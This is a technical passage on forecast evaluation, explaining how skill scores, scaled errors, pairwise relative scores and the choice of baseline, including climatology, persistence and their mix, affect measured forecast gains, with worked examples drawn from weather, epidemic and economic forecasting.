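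The better accounting depends on the purpose. If every degree of error costs a user the same amount of money, the first step was worth twice as much as the second. Bits are better for measuring how much information each step added.

### When exaggeration pays

Subtracting a baseline's score doesn't change what a forecaster should report. The baseline's score depends on the outcome but not on the forecaster's forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery note that a proper score stays proper when such a term is added. This holds even if the baseline changes from day to day.

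Dividing by the baseline's score on each occasion does change the incentives. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 80 per cent, and the baseline is 70 per cent. The baseline's Brier score will be 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. For a report of p, the expected skill score for that day is

1 − [0.8 (1 − p)² / 0.09 + 0.2 p² / 0.49]

Division by 0.09 magnifies the forecaster's penalty on a wet day about 11 times, while division by 0.49 only doubles it on a dry one. It therefore pays to prepare for rain, and the best report is

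p = (0.8 / 0.09) / (0.8 / 0.09 + 0.2 / 0.49) = 0.96

| Report | Expected improvement in Brier score | Expected skill score for the day |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 0.010 | 38% |
| 96% | −0.016 | 61% |
| 100% | −0.030 | 59% |

Exaggerating makes the forecaster worse than the baseline but raises their expected skill score from 38 to 61 per cent. A forecaster with no information beyond the baseline's can also gain by exaggerating. If they agreed with the baseline's 70 per cent, they could report 93 per cent and expect a skill score of 43 per cent.

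Dividing one average by the other, instead of averaging the daily ratios, removes most of the problem. In 1973 Murphy compared the two methods for the Brier score and found both improper. Averaging daily skill scores may encourage considerable hedging, in which forecasters report probabilities that differ from their beliefs. Dividing the averages generally encourages only a little hedging, and the score is close to strictly proper with 100 forecasts or more. If the days in the example are independent and all have the same two probabilities, the best report falls from 96 per cent for one day to 84 per cent for ten days and 80.4 per cent for a hundred.

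The remaining incentive arises because the denominator still depends on the weather. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that this incentive disappears if the denominator is constant, such as the long-run Brier score of a climatology taken from earlier years. Forecasters often calculate the climatology from the same days they are evaluating, which makes the skill score proper only in the limit of a large sample. Gneiting and Raftery describe skill scores in general as improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

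This matters even when forecasters are honest. According to *Scoring probabilistic forecasts*, only proper scores give internally consistent evaluations, whether or not anyone is trying to influence a forecaster. An analyst who compares two computer models by their average daily skill score could choose one that forecasts 96 per cent over one that correctly forecasts 80 per cent.

### Pooling many series

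Companies often forecast thousands of products, and competitions use thousands of series in different units. Averaging kilowatt-hours with dollars is meaningless, and even when every series is in dollars, the largest ones dominate the average.

An obvious remedy is to divide each error by the random walk's error on the same occasion. But whenever a value repeats, the random walk has no error and the division fails. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, add that the distribution of such ratios has an undefined mean and an infinite variance. They proposed dividing by the random walk's average error in the data used to fit the forecast:

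scaled error = |forecast error| / mean absolute change in the earlier data

Averaging the absolute scaled errors gives the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. In the office electricity series, the nine daily changes average 16/9 = 1.78 kilowatt-hours in size. If the office uses 23 on day eleven, the AR(1) forecast of 21 has an error of 2 and a scaled error of 1.13. Hyndman and Koehler tried many measures on three ordinary series, including Disney's monthly share returns and the sales of a lubricant, and only the MASE avoided infinite or undefined values on all of them. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) supports their choice because the MASE works with the standard tests of equal accuracy, while various alternatives don't.

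The denominator is fixed before the forecasts begin, so it can't create the incentive to exaggerate. But a value below 1 doesn't prove that the forecast beat the random walk on the days being forecast. On day eleven, for example, the random walk's error was 1 kilowatt-hour, a scaled error of 0.56. If the forecast period is calmer than the earlier data, almost any method will score below 1. Forecasts several steps ahead can exceed 1 without being poor. The MASE removes the units, but readers still need the baseline's MASE for the same dates to judge skill.

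Another approach is to divide the method's average score by the baseline's for each series and take the geometric mean of these ratios. Suppose a method halves the baseline's error on one series and doubles it on another. The ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so the method seems 25 per cent worse than the baseline. Swapping the method and the baseline also gives 1.25, so each seems worse than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

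The geometric mean of the ratios has a different weakness. It can favour an overconfident forecast when each series has only a few outcomes. In *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 series from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and compared the correct forecast with one whose standard deviation was 0.85. With four outcomes per series, the correct forecast had the better average CRPS, 0.56 against 0.57, but the geometric mean of the ratios was 0.995, which favoured the overconfident forecast. With 28 outcomes per series, it was 1.005 and favoured the correct one.

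Most short series contain no extreme outcome, and the narrower forecast tends to do better on those. It does much worse on the few that contain one, but the geometric mean gives these too little weight. Average ranks and win rates can be even more misleading because they ignore the size of a loss. When Corani and colleagues scored only the 99th-percentile forecast, with four outcomes per series, the correct forecast lost on 91 per cent of the series.

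The same conflict appears in real sales data. Corani and colleagues compared two distributions for the daily sales of 30,490 items from a forecasting competition: the Poisson and the negative binomial, which allows for larger spikes in demand. For the 97.5th percentile, the Poisson had the better average rank when the test period was short, and the negative binomial did when it was longer. When they instead divided each series' score by a measure of its scale and then averaged, the negative binomial did better for every test length up to 28 days, with all three measures of scale they tried. They recommend this mean scaled score and suggest checking the result with at least two measures of scale.

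Differences between log scores need no scaling, so an analyst can average them directly over occasions and series. Each series should have its own baseline, because pooling places with different climates can create skill that isn't there. The analyst should average the gains themselves rather than bits converted from each series' ratio of typical errors. Averaging the converted bits gives minus the logarithm of the ratios' geometric mean, so it shares the geometric mean's weakness on short series.

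### When forecasters skip targets

Average scores are also hard to compare in epidemic forecast hubs, which collect forecasts from many research teams. In the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, teams chose which countries to cover, and few submitted forecasts every week. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) explain in *The influence of ensemble size and composition* that the weighted interval score, the usual measure for the hub's 23-quantile forecasts, tends to be lower when there are few cases. A model that happened to forecast mostly in quiet weeks would therefore have a better (lower) average score than an equally good one that also forecast during the surges.

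They deal with this in three steps. For each pair of models, they divide one average score by the other, using only the dates both covered. They then take the geometric mean of each model's ratios against all the others. Finally, they divide each model's mean by the reference model's mean, so a value below 1 means the model did better than the reference. In the table, model Y has no forecasts for the busy week.

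| Model | Quiet week | Busy week | Average score | Pairwise relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 100 | 55 | 0.50 |
| Y | 15 | none | 15 | 0.75 |
| Baseline | 20 | 200 | 110 | 1.00 |

Y has by far the best average, but X beat it in the only week they both forecast, and the pairwise score ranks X first. When every model covers every date, the comparisons with other models cancel and the result is the plain ratio F/B, provided that each geometric mean includes a ratio of 1 for the model against itself. Becker and colleagues use the plain ratio for the part of their study where no forecasts were missing.

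When some forecasts are missing, a model's pairwise score can depend on which rivals took part. The method also doesn't account for why a forecast is missing. A team that skipped the weeks when it expected to do worse than its rivals would still benefit, because those weeks wouldn't count in the comparison.

### Choosing a form

The difference between log scores is the best choice for forecasts that assign a probability or density to whatever happens. Its unit is meaningful, differences can be added together, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But it requires a complete distribution, which a set of 23 quantiles doesn't provide without assumptions about the gaps and tails, so the epidemic hubs have good reason to use ratios of interval scores.

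The ratio suits errors measured in the units of the series, such as the MAE and the CRPS. Dividing one average error by the other is safe with a large sample, but averaging the ratios for single events is not. The skill score contains the same information when P is zero, and is easier to explain to the public as a percentage reduction in error. A scaled average is more dependable than a geometric mean of ratios for pooling such errors across series, unless each series has a long test period. The pairwise score is worth its extra complexity only when the forecasters covered different targets.

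This choice matters much less if authors publish F and B for each series, because readers can then calculate the difference, the ratio or the skill score themselves. They can't recover F and B from a skill score alone.

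## What happens when the baseline is weak?

A forecast's gain depends on the baseline's score as much as on the forecast's own. If the baseline scores one bit worse than it could have, every forecast's measured gain over it is one bit larger. In the three-part identity, this extra gain is the baseline's shortfall.

### One forecast and two baselines

Suppose a series with variance 1 follows an AR(1) process with normal errors. A forecaster who knows the coefficient φ issues the best possible one-step-ahead forecast. That forecast uses only the series' own past, so any gain over the baseline comes entirely from the baseline's weakness.

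The forecast's mean squared error is 1 − φ², and climatology's is 1, the variance of the series. The random walk's is the average squared change from one value to the next. Both values have a variance of 1 and their covariance is φ, so

random walk's MSE = 1 + 1 − 2φ = 2(1 − φ)

If each baseline states the correct spread for its own errors, the gains are

gain over climatology = ½ log₂ [1 / (1 − φ²)]

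gain over the random walk = ½ log₂ [2(1 − φ) / (1 − φ²)] = ½ log₂ [2 / (1 + φ)]

| φ | Gain over climatology (bits) | Gain over the random walk (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 1.68 | 0.02 |

At φ = 0.8, the same forecast gains almost ten times as much information over climatology as over the random walk. At φ = 0.3, the random walk is the easier baseline to beat. At φ = 0, the series is pure noise and climatology is the best forecast. Climatology then gains half a bit over the random walk, which carries every random departure from the mean forward into its forecast.

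The random walk and climatology baselines tie when 2(1 − φ) = 1, or φ = 0.5. For forecasts h steps ahead, φ^h replaces φ. If φ is 0.8, φ^h is 0.51 at three steps and 0.41 at four, so the random walk is the stronger baseline up to three steps ahead and climatology is stronger after that. Using only one of them at every horizon would overstate the gain more than necessary at some horizons.

Meteorologists have sometimes used an even weaker baseline, a random forecast. *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill* (Mittermaier, 2007) compared it with persistence in simplified scenarios and found persistence harder to beat. The formula for the random walk's error suggests why. A random draw from climatology is unrelated to the outcome, so its mean squared error is 2, and persistence does better whenever the correlation is positive. Always forecasting the mean would halve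 the random forecast's squared error, so beating a random forecast is little evidence of skill. Mittermaier argues that an expensive weather model should have to improve on "tomorrow will be like today", but concedes that this may make weather models look worse.

### Mixing climatology and persistence

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, recommended a baseline that is better than either. Both are special cases of the AR(1) formula, whose coefficient k is 0 for climatology and 1 for persistence, and a value in between mixes the two. If the latest value has a correlation of ρ with the target, the mean squared error, as a share of the variance, is

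1 − 2kρ + k² = (1 − ρ²) + (k − ρ)²

The baseline's error depends on k only through the squared distance between k and ρ. Climatology is therefore better when ρ is closer to 0 and persistence when ρ is closer to 1, which is why they tie at ρ = 0.5. Setting k = ρ removes this extra error. For an AR(1) series, this mix is the AR(1) forecast, so the forecaster in the table would gain nothing over it.

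Mixing climatology and persistence improves most on the better of the two when the autocorrelation ρ is 0.5. Each then has a mean squared error equal to the variance, while the mix has an error of 0.75 times the variance. A weather model with an error of 0.6 times the variance has a skill score of 40 per cent against either simple baseline and 20 per cent against the mix. If all errors are normally distributed and the forecasts have the correct spread, the model's information gain is 0.37 bits over either simple baseline and 0.16 bits over the mix.

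According to Murphy, meteorologists had known for more than 30 years that the mix was more accurate, and they generally agreed that a skill score should use the most accurate naive method. But this had hardly affected how they evaluated forecasts. Murphy expected the skill scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall if meteorologists adopted the mix as the baseline.

### The right centre with the wrong spread

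A baseline can have the best possible centre and still be weak because its spread is wrong. If its stated variance is a quarter of its mean squared error, the formula for the cost of a wrong spread gives

(4 − 1 − ln 4) / (2 ln 2) = 1.16 bits

Every forecast compared with this baseline gains an extra 1.16 bits. Even a copy of the baseline with its spread corrected would gain that much, which is more than the AR(1) forecast gained over climatology at φ = 0.8.

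The size of the penalty depends on the score. The table shows how much worse a normal baseline scores with the right centre but the wrong spread.

| Stated standard deviation ÷ typical error | Rise in MSE | Rise in CRPS | Rise in log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 41% | infinite |
| ¼ | none | 21% | 8.82 |
| ½ | none | 8% | 1.16 |
| 1 | none | none | 0 |
| 2 | none | 16% | 0.46 |
| 4 | none | 83% | 1.32 |

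The mean squared error ignores the spread because it uses only the centre. The log score is very sensitive to a narrow spread because a normal curve falls very quickly in its tails. Suppose an outcome is two typical errors from the centre. With the correct spread, that distance adds 2.9 bits to the log score. If the baseline's spread is half as wide, the outcome is four standard deviations away and the distance adds 11.5 bits. The narrower curve is also twice as tall, which subtracts 1 bit, so the baseline's score is about 7.7 bits worse than with the correct spread. When the outcome falls exactly on the centre, the narrower spread improves the score by only 1 bit.

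For large misses, the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the distance between forecast and outcome, so a rare surprise affects the average less than it does with the log score. The CRPS also penalises a spread that is double the correct width more than one that is half of it, whereas the log score does the opposite. An overconfident baseline can therefore score reasonably well on the CRPS and still inflate every gain measured in bits.

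The standard rule that a random walk's variance grows in proportion to the horizon can also produce the wrong spread. For an AR(1) series with φ = 0.8, it gives a variance of 4.0 at ten steps, but the random walk's actual mean squared error is only 1.79 because the series keeps returning to its mean. The excess width lowers the baseline's score by another 0.18 bits. Estimating the spread from past ten-step changes would avoid this loss.

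### Outcomes the baseline ruled out

When an outcome occurs that the baseline assigned zero probability, every forecast that gave it some probability has an infinite gain. Good and poor forecasts then have the same gain, although their log scores still differ.

Analysts often replace a baseline's zero probabilities with a small number, but the choice of that number can determine the result. Suppose the baseline gave zero probability to one in fifty of the outcomes that occurred. With a minimum probability of one in a thousand, each of these outcomes adds about 10 bits to the baseline's total log loss, or 0.2 bits per forecast on average. With a minimum of one in a million, the average is 0.4 bits, so the forecaster's apparent gain rises by 0.2 bits per forecast.

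A better solution is to mix the baseline with climatology, for example by giving climatology a weight of 5 per cent. The mixture's log score is then at most 4.3 bits worse than climatology's and at most 0.07 bits worse than the original baseline's. This works only if climatology assigns some probability to every possible outcome.

### Ten baselines for West Nile virus

Keyel and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models*, compared ten baselines for West Nile virus. They forecast the yearly number of cases affecting the nervous system in American counties from 2004 to 2021, using at least four earlier years of data for each forecast. The disease had appeared in at least half of the years in 159 counties, and less often but at least once in another 1,880.

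Most studies of the disease had used the mean as their only baseline, usually by reporting R², the share of variance a model explains. Keyel and Kilpatrick found that the county's mean was one of the weakest of the ten baselines. Five beat it in counties where cases were frequent, and six beat it where they were infrequent. The best overall was a negative binomial distribution, which allows for occasional large outbreaks, fitted to each county's past counts. It scored best in 8 of the 18 years for the first group of counties and in 9 for the second. Repeating the previous year's count never scored best in either group.

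The mean may have done worse partly because it had no spread. Keyel and Kilpatrick scored the baselines with the CRPS, and four of the ten, including the mean and the previous year's count, were single numbers. For normal errors, leaving out the spread raises the CRPS by 41 per cent even if the centre is perfect. Case counts aren't normal, so the figure would differ here, but giving the mean a sensible spread would have tested its usefulness more fairly.

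Their results also show how much the choice of score matters. Where cases were infrequent, a baseline that always predicted zero cases tied with the negative binomial for first place. Under the log score, a single case would have given that baseline an infinite penalty. If someone reused it in a study that used log scores, almost any model would show an infinite gain over it.

More data didn't help the weak baselines catch up. Keyel and Kilpatrick tested six baselines with different amounts of data. Where cases were frequent, four improved with longer records, but by similar amounts, so their ranking hardly changed. One got worse because it gave equal probability to every count from zero to the highest on record, and a longer record can only raise that maximum.

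Keyel and Kilpatrick note that the disease had no clear trend over these years, and that an autoregression would probably do better if it had. The time step matters too. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a 2026 study of West Nile forecasts, used a random walk as its baseline, although it noted that historical distributions had been competitive for this disease. Its human case data were weekly, and last week's cases probably predict this week's better than last year's predict this year's. But the random walk's failure on yearly data is a good reason to report a historical baseline as well.

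### From 10 to 93 per cent of influenza models

The choice of baseline can determine whether a whole field seems successful. In 2025, *Mind the Baseline* compared ten baselines using forecasts from COVID-19 and influenza hubs. The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10 to 93 per cent, depending on the baseline used. A public health official could therefore conclude from the same forecasts and outcomes that nearly all the models were worth having or that hardly any were.

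*Mind the Baseline* set out criteria for a suitable baseline, and none of its ten baselines met them all. Stapper and Funk's *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl* provides software with ten baselines, including the last value, an average of recent values, a trend line, values from the same time of year and several kinds of autoregression. These are probably the same ten, since Stapper (2025) released the code for *Mind the Baseline* in *Baselines_Application_Data*.

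Some baselines also changed the ranking of the models. This can happen because models often cover different weeks, and baselines differ in which weeks they forecast poorly. When two models forecast the same targets, a common baseline cancels and leaves their order unchanged. Suppose model X forecast only the quiet weeks, with an average score of 10, and model Y forecast only the busy weeks, with an average of 60. The last two columns divide each model's score by the baseline's score for the same weeks.

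| Baseline | Its score in quiet weeks | Its score in busy weeks | X's ratio | Y's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 12 | 100 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Same week in past years | 20 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Y ranks first when the baseline is the last value, but X ranks first when it is the seasonal one. Bracher (2020), in *Pairwise Comparisons*, explains that ratios of average scores are fully consistent only when every forecaster covers every target. Even with complete coverage, the ranking can change if an analyst averages the ratios for separate weeks, because the choice of baseline changes how much each week counts. Pairwise relative scores largely avoid this problem. The widely used *pairwise_comparison* function compares the other models with each other without using the baseline, which only rescales their results.

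Small differences in how people implement a baseline can also matter. *County augmented transformer for COVID-19 state hospitalizations prediction* compared forecasts of American hospital admissions from January to March 2021. One week ahead, the COVID-19 hub's ensemble had a mean absolute error of 202, against 230 for the hub's own baseline and 191 for a naive forecast. The ensemble's error was thus 12 per cent lower than the hub baseline's but 6 per cent higher than the naive forecast's. Both baselines carry the latest value forward, so the gap between them may come from details such as the date of that value. Four weeks ahead, the hub's baseline was more accurate than the naive forecast.

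### False skill from pooling places

A baseline can also be weak because it describes no particular place. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather beyond knowing each island's climate. Temperatures on both islands follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is α on one island and −α on the other. The forecasts concern whether the temperature will be above zero.

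Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days and drew the forecasts at random from each island's own climate, so the forecasts had no skill. They then calculated the climatology in the usual way, by pooling all the days. Half of the days were above zero, so the baseline was 50 per cent on both islands. As α increased, the forecasts seemed more skilful.

The same thing happens to the information gain. If α is 1, 84 per cent of days on the warm island are above zero, compared with 16 per cent on the cold one. A forecaster who states these frequencies has an average log score of 0.63 bits, while the pooled baseline scores 1 bit. The gain is 0.37 bits, although the forecaster can't tell one day from another. The table gives the expected results for such a forecaster.

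| α | Chance of a day above zero (warm / cold island) | Brier skill score | Gain over pooled baseline (bits) | Gain over own island's climatology (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 69% / 31% | 15% | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 84% / 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 0 |
| 2 | 98% / 2% | 91% | 0.84 | 0 |

The false gain is the mutual information between the weather and the name of the island. It also makes real differences in skill harder to see. When α is 2, a forecaster with no skill has a Brier skill score of 91 per cent, so a good forecaster and a mediocre one can differ by only a few points.

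Pooling can also give some places too much weight. In a second simulation, Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of rare high temperatures on two islands with the equitable threat score, which measures how well yes/no forecasts do beyond chance. The forecasts were good for one island but had no skill for the other. The combined score was 0.19 when temperatures varied equally on both islands. When they varied three times as much on the island with good forecasts, the combined score rose to 0.50, close to that island's own score of 0.53, because more than 98 per cent of the correct warnings now came from there.

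Real forecasts have the same problem. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of US forecasts of whether more than 5 millimetres of rain or snow would fall in a day. The equitable threat score was 0.415 when they pooled every location. When they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such days occurred and averaged the groups' scores, the score fell to about 0.28. About a third of the pooled score had therefore come from the pooling.

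Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each climate separately and then averaging the scores. Another option is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as the temperature exceeding the local median. The same precautions apply to seasons and times of day. They also suggest checking, before any evaluation, that the climatological forecasts themselves score zero, which would have exposed the false skill in the example of the two islands.

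### Choosing a baseline

Murphy's rule was to use the most accurate naive method, which is the right baseline for testing whether a forecast contains new information. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, a set of guidelines from 2020, recommends that authors justify their baseline and, where possible, use a published model that has already improved significantly on simpler methods. That is a harder test, but if the published model uses data other than the series' own past, the gain over it no longer measures what those data add.

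A baseline that is strong for one task may be weak for another. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, studied 67 months of data on 1,887 business customers of an online marketplace. The company's existing forecasting method, which served as their baseline, ranked second of 19 for the market total. For individual customers it ranked 23rd of 25, and its rank worsened each time they divided the customers into smaller groups. A baseline therefore has to perform well at the level of detail and the horizon used in the comparison.

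An author should choose the baseline using earlier data. One who picks it after seeing the results could report a gain of either 0.74 or 0.08 bits for the AR(1) forecast at φ = 0.8. Choosing the best of ten baselines in hindsight tends to understate the gain, because the winner will partly have been lucky. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on simulated worlds, includes an example of such luck. In a simulated epidemic with vaccination, a crude baseline drawn from other simulated worlds scored 2.86, where lower is better. The true distribution for the same epidemic without the vaccine scored 5.37. The crude baseline did better only because some of the other epidemics happened to be small, like the vaccinated one. Fixing the baseline's rule in advance, including how it handles missing data and sets the spread, prevents both kinds of selection. The rule's coefficients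 can still change as new data arrive.

Forecast skill is easier to judge against several baselines of increasing strength. In the *ForecastBench-Sim* epidemic, 19 models beat a climatological baseline, but only 7 beat a textbook SIR model, which divides people into susceptible, infectious and recovered. The SIR forecast isn't a univariate baseline, because it used the disease's parameters, and it was a single path with no allowance for uncertainty. Keyel and Kilpatrick also recommend several baselines, and the cdcepi's *Flusight-baseline* code for American influenza forecasts produces both a last-value and a seasonal one. Authors still need to name their main baseline beforehand, because otherwise they can pick whichever gives the largest gain and report that in the abstract.

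Recalibrating a baseline means adjusting its spread, and sometimes its centre, to match its past errors. If the baseline's stated variance is a quarter of what it should be, recalibration removes the 1.16 bits that every rival gains from that error. Meteorologists still debate whether the forecast should be recalibrated too. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons* (2025) discusses an argument by Rasp and colleagues that researchers should compare AI weather models with the statistically corrected output of physical models, since that is what matters in practice. It replies that the AI models might also benefit from correction.

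Researchers who want to find out whether a forecast or its baseline contains more information should correct both. A user who must act on a forecast as issued should compare it, uncorrected, with the best baseline they could build themselves. Either way, *Mind the Baseline* found that a baseline can be well calibrated and still forecast poorly.

Organisers have good reason to keep the baseline simple. The American COVID-19 hub created its baseline, a random walk, in May 2020, when there was little history to fit anything more elaborate. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* describes it as a neutral and simple point of reference. Such a rule is easy to explain and to reproduce years later. If organisers replaced it every year with the strongest method available, forecasters' gains over the baseline could shrink even while forecasts improved.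 Becker and colleagues had a similar concern when they studied the European hub, whose official ensemble had switched from the mean of the forecasts to the median. They built a reference ensemble that used the median throughout, so the switch wouldn't distort comparisons over time.

Slides from the Center for Health Security's *June Summer Series 2026* (2026) cite improvement over a baseline as evidence that influenza models are getting better. But a baseline can become easier or harder to beat even when its rule stays the same. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that only 6 of 23 influenza models beat the American hub's baseline in 2021–22, while 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The models may have improved, the season may have suited the baseline less, or both.

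A second, stronger baseline can help separate these explanations. Suppose φ falls from 0.8 in one season to 0.6 in the next. If a forecaster issues the best univariate forecast in both seasons, their gain over the random walk doubles, from 0.08 to 0.16 bits, even though they are no more skilful. An AR(1) baseline would improve on the random walk by the same amounts, so the forecaster's gain over the AR(1) would stay at zero.

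## What happens when the sample is short?

A short sample can cause two separate problems. With little past data, forecasters fit their models badly, which makes the forecasts worse. Analysts also can't measure the information gain precisely when they have few outcomes, however good the forecasts are. A company with 40 years of sales data but only three months of forecasts has just the second problem. In this section, n is the number of past observations available for fitting a model, and N is the number of forecasts that an analyst scores.

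### The cost of estimating a parameter

Imagine a series whose values scatter around a fixed mean in a normal curve with a known standard deviation σ. A forecaster who estimates the mean from n past values misses it by a random amount with variance σ²/n. Centring the curve a distance m from the true mean costs m²/(2σ²) nats, so the average cost is

(σ²/n) / (2σ²) = 1/(2n) nats

Estimating any other parameter loses about the same amount of information. Near the true value, the KL divergence grows with the square of the estimation error. A parameter with little effect on the forecast is hard to estimate from the data, so its error tends to be large, but that error also has little effect on the forecast. These two effects cancel, so estimating each parameter loses about 1/(2n) nats, or 0.72/n bits. This assumes that the model can represent the true distribution, that the forecaster chooses the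 parameter values that make the past data most probable, and that n is large compared with the number of parameters.

Estimating a useless parameter from n observations improves the fit to those observations by about 1/(2n) nats per observation, because the parameter fits noise in them. It also worsens forecasts of new data by about the same amount. A model's fit therefore overstates its performance on new data by about 1/n nats per parameter. Akaike's information criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, corrects for this overstatement.

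In this example, five variables added to a univariate baseline contain 0.05 nats of new information. The table shows how much of that gain remains after subtracting the loss from estimating their five coefficients.

| Past observations (n) | Cost of five parameters (nats) | Net gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.125 | −0.075 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 500 | 0.005 | 0.045 |

With 20 observations, the richer model forecasts worse than the baseline even though its extra variables matter. It matches the baseline at about 50. In the three-part identity, this disadvantage is part of the model's shortfall. The random walk requires estimating only a spread, which is one reason it is so hard to beat in short samples.

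### Useful variables in a losing model

When a larger model loses to a smaller one nested within it, the extra variables may be useless, or they may be useful but too costly to estimate. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, which a journal published in 2007, propose a correction that helps to separate these cases. If Y is the outcome, F₁ the smaller model's forecast and F₂ the larger model's, they calculate for each occasion

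(Y − F₁)² − [(Y − F₂)² − (F₁ − F₂)²]

Without the last term, this is the ordinary difference in squared error. If the extra variables are useless, the two forecasts differ only because of estimation noise. That noise raises the larger model's mean squared error (MSE) by roughly the average of (F₁ − F₂)², so subtracting this average from the larger model's MSE corrects for it.

The expression simplifies to

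2 (Y − F₁)(F₂ − F₁)

which is positive whenever the larger model moved the forecast in the right direction. If the outcome is 5 and the forecasts are 3 and 8, the larger model has the bigger error because it overshot. But it was right to go above 3, and the corrected difference is 2 × 2 × 5 = 20.

To test whether the extra variables help, an analyst averages these values over the N forecasts and divides the average by its standard error. A result above 1.645 is significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test. The statistic doesn't exactly follow a normal curve, so Clark and West checked the test in 48 sets of simulations where the extra variables were useless. At the 10 per cent level, the test should have rejected the smaller model 10 per cent of the time, but the median rate was 8 per cent with the correction and 0.8 per cent without it.

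One set of simulations imitated monthly share returns, with an MSE of 18 and a single useless predictor. The models used the latest 120 months. For normal forecasts, a loss of 1/(2n) nats corresponds to a proportional rise of 1/n in the MSE, so the expected rise here was 18/120, or 0.15. The actual rise was 0.24. The predictor changed slowly and its shocks were correlated with the returns, so the standard conditions held only approximately.

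The uncorrected test also misses useful predictors. When the predictor really reduced the MSE by about 5 per cent, a gain of about 0.04 bits, the uncorrected test detected the improvement in only 3 per cent of simulations with 360 monthly forecasts, compared with 19 per cent for the corrected test.

Clark and West also compared an AR(1) model of American GDP growth with a larger model that added four past values of an index of economic activity, over 80 quarters from 1985 to 2004. When they fitted both to the latest 67 quarters, the AR(1) had an MSE of 3.89 and the larger model 3.93. The correction was about 1, a quarter of the larger model's MSE, and the test statistic was 2.07. The index therefore seems to contain information about growth that the AR(1) lacks, although using it made the forecasts slightly worse.

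The second example used monthly share returns from 1964 to 2004. Adding the ratio of dividends to prices raised the MSE from 18.92 to 19.57, and the correction slightly more than offset the increase. The test statistic was only 0.04, so the extra variable may have been useless here.

The corrected difference can be used to test for a gain but not to estimate its size. If the forecaster knew the true coefficients, the larger model would reduce the MSE by the average of (F₁ − F₂)², and the correction would add the same amount. The corrected difference is therefore about twice the improvement that the variables could provide with known coefficients. An author who uses the test should still report the uncorrected gain, which is what users of the forecasts would have received.

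### Testing the model or the method

Giacomini and White (2003) argue in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, published in *Econometrica* in 2006, that estimation error should count against a forecast. They evaluate the whole forecasting method, which includes the model, how it is estimated and which past data are used. A good model can forecast badly if its coefficients are imprecise, and that imprecision affects anyone who uses its forecasts.

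The two approaches have different null hypotheses. Let L₁ and L₂ be the two forecasts' losses, such as their squared errors. The older approach, which Kenneth West formalised in 1996, tests

E[L₁ − L₂] = 0 at the parameters' true values

If the smaller of two nested models is correct, this holds automatically, however many useless parameters the larger one has. Giacomini and White instead test

E[L₁ − L₂ | information at the time] = 0 at the estimated values

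Under this hypothesis, nobody could predict which forecast will do better next time. The amount of past data used for estimation stays fixed, for example at the latest ten years, so the estimation error doesn't disappear as the number of forecasts grows.

One study shows how much the choice of method can matter. It forecast eight American economic variables from 146 monthly series, using three techniques for limiting the number of parameters. For the four price indexes, none of the techniques was distinguishable from a univariate autoregression. For the four measures of real activity, Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls the coefficients towards preset values, did best. A technique that selected variables one after another often did worse than an autoregression or a random walk, although it used the same data as shrinkage.

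*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2020) argues that the second hypothesis can't be true when forecasters estimate their models on a moving window of fixed length. For squared error, the hypothesis requires that, at every date, either the two forecasts are identical or the true conditional mean lies exactly halfway between them, which is hard to reconcile with estimates that keep changing. Zhu and Timmermann also find that the approach can reject far too often or too rarely when used to test average accuracy, and they propose an alternative.

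Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, organise the literature around the same two approaches. Clark and West's test suits someone who wants to know whether a variable contains new information, such as an economist testing a theory. A forecaster choosing a method for next quarter should include the estimation error. In the GDP example, the economist would conclude that the activity index contains new information, but the forecaster would have no reason to switch from the AR(1). The forecaster might switch once there are more data to fit.

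### A climatology from a few years

Baselines have estimation error too, and a climatology often rests on very few years. Suppose yearly values are independent and follow a fixed normal distribution, and an analyst builds the baseline from the mean and standard deviation of n years. If those years came before the forecasts, the baseline is worse than the true climatology, so every forecast's gain is too high. If they are the same years that the analyst scores, the baseline is fitted to the outcomes, so the gains are too low.

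| Years | Added to the gain by using earlier years (bits) | Subtracted by using the scored years (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With ten years of data, the choice between the two kinds of climatology changes the gain by 0.41 bits. The rule of 1/(2n) nats per parameter gives estimates for the first column of 0.14 bits with ten years and 0.29 with five. These estimates are too low because the values in a small sample sometimes lie close together by chance, which gives the baseline far too narrow a spread.

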